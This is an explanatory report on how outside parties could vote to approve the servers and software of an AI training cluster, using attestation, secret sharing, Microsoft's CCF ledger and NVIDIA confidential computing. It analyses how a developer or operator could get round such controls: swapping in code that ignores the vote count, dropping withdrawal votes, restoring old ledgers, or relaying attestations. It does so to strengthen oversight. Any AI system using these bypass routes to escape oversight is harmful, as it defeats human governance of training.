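# Outside Votes over the Machines and Code of an AI Training Cluster

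## What it would mean for outsiders to vote on a training cluster

An outside vote over a training cluster is an arrangement in which parties other than an AI model's developer decide which machines may help train the model and which software those machines may run. Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, is several months into training a new one and wants to add 1,000 servers and move the whole run to a new version of its training software. Both changes need approval from at least three of five outside parties, which could be, for example, two government agencies, an auditing firm, a university laboratory and a partner company. These five parties are called the members, and together they form the consortium. The developer's engineers can install the servers and copy the new software across without the members' approval, but neither the servers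 nor the software can then obtain the cryptographic key that unlocks the half-trained model, so they can't take part in the run.

A training cluster is a large group of computers with links fast enough for all of them to work on one model at once. Each computer, called a node, is a server with ordinary processors and accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the arithmetic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators as an example of what a frontier developer uses. Servers commonly hold eight accelerators, so that makes about 12,500 nodes, and the extension in the example would enlarge such a cluster by 8 percent. It matters which nodes join a run because each one typically receives part of the model and part of the training data, and the other nodes use its results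 in their own work.

Controlling admission has precedent in *Agora* (2026), a design for training language models on machines scattered across the internet. Its gatekeeper decides which nodes may participate and lets the admitted ones authenticate each other afterwards. It screens nodes before they join because removing them later would disrupt the run. A single authority makes the decision in that design, whereas five parties share it in the example above.

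Training takes weeks or months, and machines can fail during that time, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model, usually with whatever the software needs to resume training. Engineers go back to the last checkpoint after a crash, and they can also take a checkpoint elsewhere and train it differently. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts checkpoints among the sensitive assets of training and describes them as months of compute, which makes them the obvious thing to lock. A developer that cannot open its latest checkpoint with unapproved software can still start over, but it loses those months of compute.

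### How a distant voter can know what a server is running

The members cannot see into the servers, and the arrangement is meant to spare them from having to take the developer's word. The usual solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Modern processors have TEEs, and so do some accelerators, including the H100, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The isolation should hold even against the owner of the hardware, though an owner with tools and time can mount physical attacks that weaken this protection considerably.

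*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how a TEE gives a remote party evidence of what it contains. When the new training software starts inside the TEE, the chip computes a cryptographic hash of the loaded code, called the measurement. This is a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same code and changes if even one character changes. The chip puts the measurement in a report with details of its own configuration, then signs the report with a key bound to that piece of hardware. The signed report is called the attestation. A verifier, here a program working for the members, checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates to confirm that the report came from a genuine chip and not a program imitating one. It then compares the measurement with those on the allowlist, the members' list of approved machines and measurements. If the measurement matches an approved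 value, the expected code is running inside the TEE.

In the example, the allowlist includes the old software's measurement but not the new software's. A vote for the update adds the new measurement to the list, and a vote for the servers adds 1,000 machines.

A hash identifies code without revealing what the code does; in Imamura's words it is "just an identifier, not a semantic guarantee." If the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the program exactly, the members can compute the correct hash themselves. But frontier training software is secret, so they would probably get the hash from the developer, and a match would show only that code with that hash is running. A measurement also covers only what the chip hashed. In virtual machines, Imamura explains, the launch measurement describes the initial state, and a separate mechanism has to record the files that the machine opens later.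 A settings file or a new dataset could therefore change a training run without changing the launch measurement, and to detect this the members would have to insist on measurements of those files too.

### How three of five can hold one key

Attestation provides evidence but does not by itself stop an unapproved server. For the vote to be binding, such a server must lack something it needs, most naturally the key that decrypts the checkpoint. Key release means giving that key only to a machine whose attestation matches the allowlist. Who holds the key before its release also matters, because the vote is only advisory if the developer holds it, and a single member who holds it decides alone.

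Secret sharing avoids both. It splits a key into n shares so that any k of them recover it and fewer reveal nothing, which is one form of a k-of-n threshold. The method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 needs little more than school algebra. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. Someone picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say y = 7 + 4x, and gives each member one point on it: 11 at x = 1, 15 at x = 2, 19 at x = 3. Two points fix a line. The members holding 11 and 15 can see that it climbs by 4 at each step, so they go back one step from 11 and arrive at 7. A member alone has one point, and lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a prime, so that a lone share gives away nothing at all.)

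To require three of five members, the line is replaced by a parabola, which three points determine. With y = 7 + 2x + x², the five shares are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three members recover the key as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers, but two members can't recover the key.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't protect the key from the people and machines that carry it out. Whoever picks the curve knows the key, and any machine on which three members combine their shares holds the key in memory. If the developer's administrators can read that memory, they can copy the key during the first successful vote and keep it permanently. One alternative is to keep the whole key inside a TEE, in a program that releases it only after three valid signatures. No member then holds a share, but the key's security depends on that program, so the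 members have to check its measurement as carefully as that of the training software.

### Owning, operating and voting

"Controlling" a cluster can refer to three different roles. The hardware owner owns the machines and controls physical access to them. The operator starts the machines, repairs them and manages their host software day to day. A member votes on changes and need not own or run anything.

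One company often holds the first two roles, and it need not be the developer. *AI Security Priorities* names two partnerships between AI companies and cloud providers, OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. In such partnerships, the cloud provider typically owns and operates the servers and the developer decides what to train on them. This gives the cloud provider some power to refuse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers using that power, for instance by requiring developers to submit audit results before they get access to large amounts of compute. It also warns that cloud providers may grant too much access because they profit from it. It would prefer that regulatory mandates settle the decisions and the providers enforce them, which would separate the vote from the operation of the machines.

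The hardest case is when a developer both owns and operates its cluster. The members then hold only votes and perhaps key shares. They cannot unplug a server or replace a faulty one, and everything they learn about the cluster comes from machines in the developer's building.

### Internal rules, audits and public logs

Several more familiar safeguards resemble an outside vote. Many software companies require a second engineer to approve a change before it goes live. This two-person rule catches mistakes and hinders rogue employees, but it does not constrain the company, because both engineers answer to the same managers, who can waive it. Ansari compares multiparty control of training to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* draws a similar comparison with permissive action links, locks that several authorized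 people must open before anyone can use a weapon. The comparison fits the mechanism better than the politics, because people who jointly unlock a nuclear weapon normally serve one government, while the five members in the example would be of little use if they all answered to the same authority.

An audit also brings in outsiders. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as a rigorous check by a third party that can see a great deal of non-public information. The auditor tests whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and whether the way it builds and runs its systems meets the relevant standards. Such an auditor could read governance records and interview staff, and would learn far more than they could from a hash. But the developer can go on training while the auditor writes up a conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues warn that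 the conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. A vote takes place before a change and delays it until the vote is decided. Audits and votes are complementary, because a voting member without an audit has only a hash to go on.

A public log records which code ran on which machines and when. Anyone can read it, and it is hard to rewrite unnoticed. It can expose an unapproved change, but only afterwards, and only if the change was logged. A key-release program could ensure that changes are logged by withholding the key until the entry exists. A log may be enough against a developer that fears exposure, but it does very little against one that has decided to accept the embarrassment.

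### What the vote is for

The reasons for involving outsiders are partly commercial and partly strategic. O'Gara and colleagues argue that competition may push companies to release models before properly assessing the risks, and that developers or states who suspect their rivals of breaking a rule will be tempted to break it too. A binding vote would give each side some assurance that the other is following the rule.

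The scheme is meant to prevent a developer from changing a model's training without approval, removing monitoring, or training a model in secret. It works well against the first two. If the measured code includes both the training program and the monitoring program, altering the first or deleting the second changes the measurement, and the next server that requests the key does not get it.

Secret training is harder to prevent, because withholding a key stops only the runs that need whatever the key protects. A developer could restart some of its servers without the approved software and train a new model from scratch on unencrypted data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes modifying the chips so that they run a workload only after all the required parties have signed it. Another approach is to detect secret runs instead of blocking them. *Fingerprinting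 All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines how a cluster's operator could use the traffic between the data center and the outside world to prove to an outside verifier that no undeclared workloads ran there.

A vote over one cluster also gives outsiders no control over any other. The largest data centers are too big and use too much power to hide, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines training spread over many sites, each too small to cross a regulator's monitoring threshold. Thermal and electrical monitoring would miss sites that small. Nor can a voting procedure make the members competent, and three of five may approve a dangerous change because they did not understand it.

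### Where the idea stands

The general idea dates back to at least 2020, when *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* proposed research on "shareable execution control." It gave as perhaps the simplest example a computer that runs a program only after several users have entered their passwords. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* later described digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large uses of compute, but called the proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) used the term "shared model governance" for training or inference that requires all parties' agreement, and described doing this with TEEs as hypothetical. In April 2026, Ansari still gave multiparty control of training runs the lowest of four feasibility ratings, noting that "No prototype exists" and that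 nobody had settled how to manage the keys, choose the signatories, or handle a signatory who fails to respond.

Searches of the web, the research literature and the news on December 6, 2026 found no frontier developer that had given outsiders a binding vote over its training cluster, though they could have missed a private arrangement. Developers have offered outsiders access instead. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Voting systems are much more developed outside AI, where confidential ledgers built on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework already let their members vote to approve machines and code.

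## How a confidential ledger lets its members approve nodes and code

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is open-source software for running a ledger that several organizations share and none can change without detection. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a way for organizations that distrust one another to run a common application on machines they don't trust either, typically a cloud provider's. The paper describes a hypothetical banking application that several financial institutions control jointly. Its functions credit and debit accounts, and one function, open only to a regulator, lists every account holder whose funds exceed a threshold.

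A CCF service runs on a few nodes, three or five in most of CCF's examples. Each node keeps a copy of the ledger and runs the application inside a TEE. These nodes are not training servers, and using such a ledger to govern a separate cluster requires additional mechanisms, mainly for releasing keys. CCF is still the main precedent because its members can vote on nodes and code while someone else operates the machines.

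An approved node gets two secrets. The ledger secret is the key that encrypts the ledger's confidential entries. The private key of the service identity lets nodes prove to users that they belong to the real service. The trusted nodes share both secrets and pass them to a new node only after checking its attestation. An unapproved server can store the encrypted ledger, but it can't read the confidential entries or pose as the service.

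### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose the five outside parties from the training example govern a CCF service and want to move it to a new software version. One of them writes a proposal, a short text file listing the desired actions, and signs it with a private key. Here the action is `add_node_code` and its argument is the new version's measurement.

The nodes pass the proposal to the constitution, the program that sets which changes members can propose and how many votes each needs. The members agree on this program before the service starts. Microsoft divides it into three JavaScript functions. The first, `validate()`, checks that the proposal is well formed. Then `resolve()` checks whether the proposal has enough votes to be accepted. At this point it has none, so it stays open. Once `resolve()` accepts a proposal, `apply()` carries it out.

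The other members now send signed ballots. A ballot in CCF is a small program that receives the proposal, can read the current state of the service and returns true or false. Many ballots always return true, but a member can attach conditions. A sample in Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* approves the renewal of a node's certificate only if the new certificate lasts no longer than 365 days. The nodes rerun all the ballots whenever a new ballot arrives, so a conditional yes can become a no if the service has changed. Members needn't be online at the same time, and the proposer can withdraw the proposal while it is open. Submitting a proposal does not count as voting for it. In Microsoft's walk-through with three members, the proposer sends a separate ballot in favor, the second member votes against, and the proposal passes when the third member approves it.

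When the last necessary vote arrives, `apply()` adds the new measurement to the table of permitted code and marks it "AllowedToJoin". Under the default constitution, this change also invalidates every other open proposal, presumably because members voted on those based on the old list.

A machine needs its own approval even after the members have approved its code. The operator starts a server with the new software and asks to join, and the existing nodes compare the server's attestation with the table. If it matches, they record the server as PENDING. Under the procedure in Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*, the members then vote to change that node's status to TRUSTED. One proposal can list several nodes, and it takes effect for all of them or none.

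Howard and colleagues recorded a complete node replacement in a test with three nodes and three members. They killed the node that was coordinating the service, and the two remaining nodes chose a new coordinator. Test software acting as the operator then prepared a fourth machine, which appears as pending in entry 198,408 of the ledger. The entry numbers are high because a simulated user kept writing to the ledger. In entry 207,341 the first member proposes to trust the new node and remove the dead one, and that member's ballot follows in entry 208,098. Entry 209,096 contains the second member's ballot, the verdict "Accepted" and the new status of both nodes, so the change took effect on approval without an administrator having to carry it out. The test shows only the mechanics, since a script cast both ballots and each would have approved any proposal.

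All these governance entries are in plain text, and members sign each proposal and ballot they submit. Anyone with a copy of the ledger can therefore check who approved which measurement without needing the ledger secret.

A full upgrade repeats these steps. Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* describes a service with three nodes, whose members first approve the new measurement, then admit three nodes that run the new version, and then retire the old three. Last, they remove the old measurement from the table. Until they do, a machine with the old software can still request to join, which is dangerous if they upgraded to fix a security flaw. Retiring a node also doesn't take back the secrets it has already received, so the members can vote to replace the ledger secret and encrypt later entries with a fresh key.

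What the members approve depends on the chip. CCF originally ran on Intel's SGX, where a single measurement identifies the code in the TEE. AMD's SEV-SNP isolates a whole virtual machine. According to Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP*, members can approve a security policy for the application's container and a measurement of the utility virtual machine that launches it. On Azure they can instead accept any utility machine whose measurement a particular issuer has endorsed. This is convenient, but it lets the issuer release new versions of this layer without another vote, and on Azure the cloud provider supplies the layer. JavaScript applications are stored in the ledger itself, and members replace them through a separate proposal that leaves the nodes' measurement unchanged, so a user who checked only the attestation would not notice the change.

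### Majorities and vetoes

The default constitution accepts a proposal when a strict majority of all active members has voted for it, so a member who never responds has the same effect as one who votes against. In the example in Microsoft's *Governance*, four equal members need three votes, because two are only half. The five outside parties would also need three.

Microsoft also supplies a variant in which any single vote against a proposal rejects it at once. Its sample code still accepts a proposal as soon as a majority votes in favor, and the nodes carry out an accepted proposal immediately. In a group of four, three members can therefore pass a proposal before the fourth has read it, so a member can block a proposal only by voting against it before a majority approves.

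Because the constitution is a program, members can give some parties more votes than others or set a different threshold for each action. They can also replace the constitution by a vote under its existing rules. Under the default rules, any three of the five outside parties could rewrite the constitution or expel the other two. Under the procedure in Microsoft's *Adding New Members*, a new member must sign a digest of the service's current state before voting, ideally after auditing the constitution and the list of trusted nodes.

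### The machines' vote and the members' vote

The machines in CCF also vote among themselves, to keep the service running when some of them fail. All nodes need the same ledger, so one of them, the primary, puts the entries in order and sends them to the rest. An entry is final once a majority of the nodes has copied it along with a later signature that covers it. If the primary stops responding, the other nodes elect a new one. A node votes only for a candidate whose ledger is at least as up to date as its own. Organizations have no say in these votes. A service with three nodes can lose one and keep running, and a service with five can lose two.

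In many blockchains, the machines' vote also protects against cheating, because different parties run the machines. These systems often use Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols, which stay correct as long as enough participants, often two-thirds, follow the rules. Howard and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic in the cloud, where the parties do not all run their own nodes. If one company runs every machine, it can make them all agree on anything. CCF instead relies on TEEs, which are supposed to prevent a node from breaking the protocol's rules, though it can still crash.

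When a developer owns and operates its whole cluster, agreement among the machines does not restrain it, so only the members' vote can. The functions that count and apply that vote run on the developer's own hardware, but the TEEs stop the developer from changing the count. If the developer broke into even one trusted node, however, it would have the ledger secret and the service's private key. Adding more nodes would not prevent this, because all trusted nodes share both.

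The machines' vote still matters in one way. A change to the set of nodes takes effect only when a majority of the old set and a majority of the new set have copied it. An operator can't use this to push through a change that the members refused, but it can switch off enough machines to delay one that they approved.

### An operator with or without a seat

*Governance* sets out two likely arrangements for the operator. In the first, the operator hosts the service without being a member. It starts the network, which the members then open. It can later propose new nodes, but they stay pending until the members vote. It cannot add or remove members or update the code, even to install a security patch. This keeps the operator, in Microsoft's words, "completely out of the trust boundary". It also slows maintenance, because a failed machine cannot be replaced until enough members have responded.

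In the second arrangement, the operator is a member with special powers. It can add and remove nodes and approve new code by itself, so it can fix problems quickly. The constitution may still bar it from admitting new members or completing a recovery. But Microsoft concedes, "A code update could contain changes that allow the operator to bypass constitution restrictions."

To bypass the constitution, the operator would prepare a version of CCF that ignores `resolve()`, approve its measurement alone, and admit nodes that run it. Their attestations would be genuine and match the table, so the old nodes would send them the ledger secret and the service's private key. The operator could then do everything the constitution forbids, and the other members would see only a new measurement in the ledger. Anyone who can approve code alone therefore effectively holds every other power too, including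 a developer given that right "for urgent patches".

The power to approve nodes can be separated from the power to approve code. Howard and colleagues mention a constitution that lets an operator add or remove nodes on its own. If the members keep the vote on code, every new node still has to run software they approved, and the operator can return a broken server to service within minutes. For a cluster with thousands of servers, this seems to me more workable than either of Microsoft's arrangements, although the members would lose their say over how many machines take part.

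Microsoft adds that "work is in progress" on a service that would mitigate the bypass. The most likely candidate is Signing Transparency, a public ledger built on CCF that records who signed which software release and when. Microsoft now lists it as generally available but doesn't present it as the promised remedy. It covers four of Microsoft's own services, so an outside consortium would presumably have to run its own copy of the open-source ledger application. IOActive's *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), which Microsoft commissioned, found that the ledger must record a code upgrade before the upgrade can run. Microsoft describes the benefit as "detection over prevention", so an operating member could still approve a malicious update. For CCF, Microsoft's *Releases* lists "self-transparent code update policies" in a pre-release of March 2026 but doesn't explain them.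 At best, the remedy is partly in place, and nothing in it restores the members' vote on code.

### Whom CCF distrusts

Howard and colleagues intend CCF to protect confidentiality and integrity without trusting the host machines, operators, users, operating systems, boot firmware, or hypervisor, which is the software that divides a server into virtual machines. They assume that a malicious host may alter the stored files or replace them with older ones. No individual member needs to be trustworthy either, provided that the consortium has several independent parties and a suitable constitution.

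They do trust the hardware and its manufacturer, and they trust a TEE once its attestation passes the check. They also assume that the code inside the TEE, both CCF and the application, has no significant errors.

That last assumption has already failed once. IOActive reviewed CCF and Signing Transparency between April and June 2025 and found a typing error that kept CCF from fully validating the attestations of AMD chips. IOActive rated the flaw a medium risk, confirmed that Microsoft had fixed it, and judged the software robust overall, but the error was in the check that blocks code the members have not approved. The review did not cover the hardware or the initial setup of a service, and IOActive warned that someone who set up a service with a compromised TEE and compromised software could make malicious changes later. A new service trusts its first nodes automatically, so the members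 have to inspect those nodes before they vote to open it.

Howard and colleagues do, however, assume that operators will not deliberately attack the service's availability or performance. CCF copes with crashes and network delays, but they describe no specific defense against an operator who tries to stop the service. The assumption is reasonable for a cloud provider, which earns money by keeping its customers' services running. A developer that dislikes the members' decisions may instead want the service to stop.

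Stopping the ledger wouldn't help such a developer get new code approved, but it could help keep old code approved. Members' votes to withdraw a software version have to travel through the developer's network to the developer's machines. The developer can drop those messages and keep the old version on the list for as long as it likes, unless approvals expire automatically or the members have another way to cut it off.

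### Recovery shares and the new identity

If a majority of the nodes fails at once, the service can't add entries, and someone has to restart it from a stored copy of the ledger. The confidential entries in that copy can't be decrypted without the ledger secret. CCF stores this secret in the ledger, encrypted with a second key, and splits that key into n shares, any k of which can reconstruct it. It encrypts each share for one member and also stores the shares in the ledger.

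Only members who have registered an encryption key receive a share. The members can set k anywhere between one and the number of share-holders. If the founders don't specify k, Microsoft sets it to the initial number of members, so a single lost key can block a recovery.

The operator begins the recovery by starting one or more nodes from the surviving ledger, as Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* explains. These nodes restore the plain-text entries, including the lists of members and permitted code. The members then check the new network and vote on whether to open it. Once they agree, at least k of them submit their shares, and a TEE rebuilds the key and decrypts the rest. The members who submit shares need not be the ones who voted for the recovery.

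The recovered service has a new identity, with a new private key and certificate, because the old private key existed only in the TEEs' memory and disappeared with them. Users can also tell from the new identity that the ledger may have lost its most recent entries, either because no surviving node had them or because the operator supplied an old copy of the ledger. To prevent confusion between rival copies, the proposal in Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares* names both the old and new identities, and the ledger records them.

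A missing entry could be the vote in which the members withdrew approval from a machine or a software version. An operator could restore that approval by shutting everything down and restarting from an older copy of the ledger. The members can refuse to open the service, but they would first have to notice the gap, so they have good reason to keep copies of the ledger outside the operator's reach.

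Two options that Microsoft labels experimental would weaken this safeguard. With local sealing, a node encrypts the ledger secret with a key derived from its own processor and software, so it can recover the secret after a restart without the members' shares. With the self-healing option, restarted nodes compare their ledgers, choose the most advanced one and open the service without a member vote. With both, a service could return without any action by members, but only on the same processors and with the same measurement and policy. The ledger records their use. In a pre-release of August 2025, Microsoft also allowed the constitution to be changed during a recovery, so members would need to reread it before voting to reopen the service. A consortium that wants to bind its operator should probably avoid the self-healing option, because it removes that vote.

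### From Managed CCF to Azure confidential ledger

Microsoft also offered CCF's voting as a cloud product, Azure Managed CCF. In *Announcing the Public Preview of Azure Managed Confidential Consortium Framework*, ShubhraS (2023) said customers wanted governance shared among several parties that would continue even if some members left. Microsoft's *Overview of Azure Managed Confidential Consortium Framework* says that Microsoft ran the machines and that customers could write a constitution and vote on changes.

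A sample installation in Microsoft's *View the members in an Azure Managed CCF resource* has two members. One belongs to the customer's IT group, and the other is an operator with the owner "Microsoft Azure". Only Microsoft's member has an encryption key, so under CCF's rules only Microsoft would hold a recovery share. By contrast, one of CCF's sample constitutions denies operator powers to any member who holds a share. The tutorial has only one customer, so it is weak evidence of how a real consortium would have divided the shares.

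Microsoft has since deprecated Managed CCF, ended updates and support, and advised customers to move to Azure confidential ledger. In describing this product, which also runs on CCF, Microsoft says that a customer's administrators can create and delete ledgers, but does not mention a customer vote on nodes or code. In 2024, Microsoft's *Architecture* promised an "optional consortium notion" for the future. The June 2026 version no longer contains that promise.

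Microsoft therefore appears to govern the code of Azure confidential ledger itself, while Signing Transparency gives outsiders a record of its releases. Microsoft says the product's design prevents access by its own developers, datacenter technicians and cloud administrators. That may well be true of the data inside the TEEs, even if Microsoft chooses which software the TEEs run.

It is unclear whether independent members have ever used CCF to restrain an operator. Howard and colleagues name Managed CCF and Azure confidential ledger as production services, but they don't describe a group of independent organizations governing either one, and their example of a banking consortium is hypothetical. Anyone can run the open-source version without announcing it, so a consortium of independent members may exist privately.

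## How a vote could control a training cluster through its keys

A vote restrains a developer only if some part of the training cluster cannot work until the vote has passed. In a confidential ledger, the existing nodes enforce the vote by withholding the ledger's secrets, but an ordinary training cluster has nothing comparable. Its servers run whatever the developer installs, even if five outside members have recorded objections in a ledger.

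Keys can provide the missing connection between the members' votes and the training cluster. The members would govern a small voting service, such as a five-node CCF ledger, that runs alongside the cluster and does no training. The service would store the results of their votes and hold the keys that the training servers need.

### From a vote to a key

The members change the allowlist by vote, and the service stores it inside its TEEs. If the allowlist were in an ordinary database on the developer's machines, an administrator could add an entry, and every later check would use the wrong list. For a training server, an entry has to cover the identities of its chips, the measurement of the virtual machine containing the training software, and the firmware and settings of its accelerators. Settings matter because a genuine chip can start in a mode meant for debugging. NVIDIA (2025) states in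 release notes for its GPUs (the type of accelerator it sells) that a GPU in developer-tools mode fails attestation.

When a training server starts, it asks the service for keys. The service replies with a random number, which the server's chips must include in the reports they sign. Without that number, the operator could save a good report, change the software and send the old report again.

The server needs attestations from both its processor and its GPUs, a check described in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Each GPU has a private signing key, fused into the chip at manufacture, that neither software nor firmware can read. NVIDIA's verification service checks the GPU's signed report and measurements from the TEE of an AMD or Intel processor against known good values. If the members checked only the processor, the approved software might hand the decrypted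 model to a GPU whose memory an administrator can read. A GPU check alone would confirm that the chip is genuine, but not which program is sending it work.

If everything matches the allowlist, the service releases the keys, encrypted so that only the TEE that produced the attestation can decrypt them. Without this encryption, the operator's host software, which carries all these messages, could pass along a genuine attestation and keep the keys sent in reply.

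NVIDIA's hardware already has a safeguard against starting work too early, but a developer could bypass it. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until a "ready" bit is set. According to the release notes, either the attestation software or the user can set it. This protects a careful customer from its own mistakes, but a developer that wanted to skip the members' check could set the bit by hand, and then only the missing keys would stop it.

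Three kinds of key are worth withholding. The checkpoint key decrypts the partly trained model. The data key decrypts the training data, but withholding it gives little control over a developer that collected the data and probably still has a copy. The network keys let servers read one another's traffic, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that handing them out selectively could limit how many chips can join a cluster.

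The network keys also protect the checkpoint. During training, servers exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how the model's weights should change at each step. Calculating the gradients takes most of the compute, and applying them takes little. So an operator that knew the starting weights and recorded every combined gradient could rebuild the current model without opening a checkpoint. Microsoft therefore lists gradient updates, along with weights and checkpoints, among the things confidential training should hide from rogue administrators.

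Finally, the approved software must encrypt each new checkpoint before writing it, and must not send a readable copy anywhere else. Microsoft is working on a control for the second requirement. Russinovich's *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* outlines a "Virtual Data Diode" that makes a server's network policy part of what the server attests. With a control like this, the members could approve the destinations a server may contact as well as the code it runs.

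Much of this chain is already commercially available. NVIDIA offers a reference design in which a model stays encrypted until attestation succeeds and a "Key Broker Service" releases the key. Checking a server before trusting it with data is also spreading beyond specialists. NVIDIA describes its use in Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud, although for running models, not training them.

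The scheme is unusual in who sets the conditions for releasing a key. In commercial products, the key's owner normally sets them. Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, which Russinovich lists as a preview, comes closer to a vote. Two companies each encrypt their own dataset and attach their own release policy, so an analysis that needs both datasets has to satisfy both companies. Each company has a veto because the other needs its data, but five outside parties bring nothing to a developer's training run, so the scheme has to put something of the developer's under their joint control.

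### Voting beside the training loop

Members vote on changes to software and machines, which are far rarer than training steps. Training repeats the same step in a loop, and a 100-day run at ten seconds per step would repeat it 864,000 times. No committee could vote that often, and because the steps are so similar, it would have nothing meaningful to decide.

The voting service therefore acts only when a server needs a key. A server that crashes and restarts gets its keys again automatically if its machine and software are still on the allowlist. The members can also approve spare machines in advance. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips in large clusters fail often enough that any restriction on which machines can join has to allow for replacements. Between key requests, the approved servers exchange data directly and never wait for the members.

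Encryption still slows them down somewhat. NVIDIA tested a server running the language model Qwen 3.5 and found that it generated between 1 and 7.5 percent fewer tokens (word fragments) per second with its confidential mode on than with it off. Training across thousands of servers involves much more communication than running a finished model, so the slowdown could be considerably larger. A developer may accept part of it anyway to protect its model from thieves.

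A server checked only at startup keeps the keys it has received, as a retired CCF node does. If the members withdraw their approval on Monday, a server that started on Sunday can continue training. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, though its release notes recommend repeating it regularly.

The members could close this gap with short-lived keys. Suppose the service issues a new checkpoint key every day, and the approved software stops when its current key expires. Each server must then attest again within a day, and a withdrawn approval takes effect by the next renewal. It would be safer for the software to measure a key's lifetime in training steps than in hours, because the operator may control the server's clock. But an outage of the voting service lasting more than a day would halt a run that may cost millions of dollars a day.

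Keeping the vote in a separate service also means the members could host it themselves. Only the developer can afford the cluster, but five small servers are cheap, and each member could keep one in its own building. The developer could then not suppress a vote by switching off the machines that count it. It could still cut its cluster off from the service, but with daily keys that would stop its own training.

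### What the hardware can attest in late 2026

Early versions of NVIDIA's technology could not have covered a large training run. The H100's first confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. A second mode combined all eight GPUs of a server and the four switches between them, but left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts that traffic for up to eight GPUs.

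In 2026 the protected unit grew from a server to a rack. NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them, and VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer this at the scale of a rack. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reported in July that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. According to a comparison by NVIDIA, the new Vera processor also supports confidential computing, the industry's name for running software in TEEs, which its predecessor Grace did not.

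A frontier training run is still far larger than a rack. A run on 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks of 72 GPUs each, and the traffic between racks leaves the protected domain. Training software normally speeds up this traffic with GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that lets a network card read a GPU's memory without going through the CPU. As late as November 2025, a guide from NVIDIA (2025) listed the feature as unsupported in confidential mode. Without it, data takes a slower route through the CPU's memory.

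Two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), later presented a confidential computing solution for several nodes in a June talk on Vera Rubin. They also listed unsolved problems, including gaps in the standards for attestation policies and the difficulty of binding separate components into one trusted system. Binding matters because a rack contains dozens of chips, each with its own signed report. If nothing ties the reports together, an operator could put a different chip in the rack and relay its attestation requests to a genuine chip elsewhere, so that every signature would be valid even though the rack was not the one the members approved.

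NVIDIA offers frontier developers a mode called Confidential Bare Metal, which lets them run sensitive work on a cloud provider's dedicated servers while keeping the provider out. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) dates its launch to October 21. NVIDIA writes in its documentation that "the tenant's host software and administrators remain trusted," and the tenant is the AI developer. The mode makes sense for a developer that fears its cloud provider, but it is of little use to members who want to restrain the developer, because the developer's own administrators remain trusted.

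NVIDIA's other two modes suit the members better because they place the training software in a confidential virtual machine or container that isolates it from privileged software on the host. The tenant normally chooses what goes into that virtual machine, so the members would have to approve its measurement. The members would also have to make sure the allowlist accepts only these two modes, because a developer could otherwise satisfy a loosely written rule about "confidential computing" with the mode that leaves the developer in control.

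### Switches, network cards and storage

Vera Rubin's network cards and Ethernet switches are separate chips from its GPUs and processors. They don't need to be trusted if the servers encrypt all data before it reaches them. A switch that receives only ciphertext can drop or delay messages and reveal which machines are communicating, but it can't read the model.

Encrypting at the speed of a training network is hard, which is a reason to let the network hardware do it. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* describes DOCA, a separate NVIDIA software layer that provides end-to-end encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second. If a network card or its companion processor does the encrypting, it has access to the unencrypted gradients and holds the network keys, so the members have to attest it too. NVIDIA supports this for some devices and documents it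 separately in *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (2023). But somebody has to combine that evidence with the evidence from the GPUs, which is again the binding problem.

Storage can stay outside the boundary at less risk because encrypted checkpoints are useless without the key. The operator can still delete a checkpoint, which mostly hurts the developer, or return last week's in place of today's. To catch a substitution, the voting service could record a hash of each new checkpoint, and the approved software could refuse to load any checkpoint that doesn't match the latest hash without the members' permission.

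A single server or rack can go through the whole chain with existing hardware. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the parts exist, but some are closer to ready than others, and no public demonstration has combined them under an outside vote.

### The chip maker, whom nobody elected

Every key release also depends on NVIDIA, which has no seat in the consortium. NVIDIA issues the certificates that distinguish its GPUs from imitations, writes the GPUs' firmware and runs the service that checks their reports. The processor's maker has the same role for the processor's TEE.

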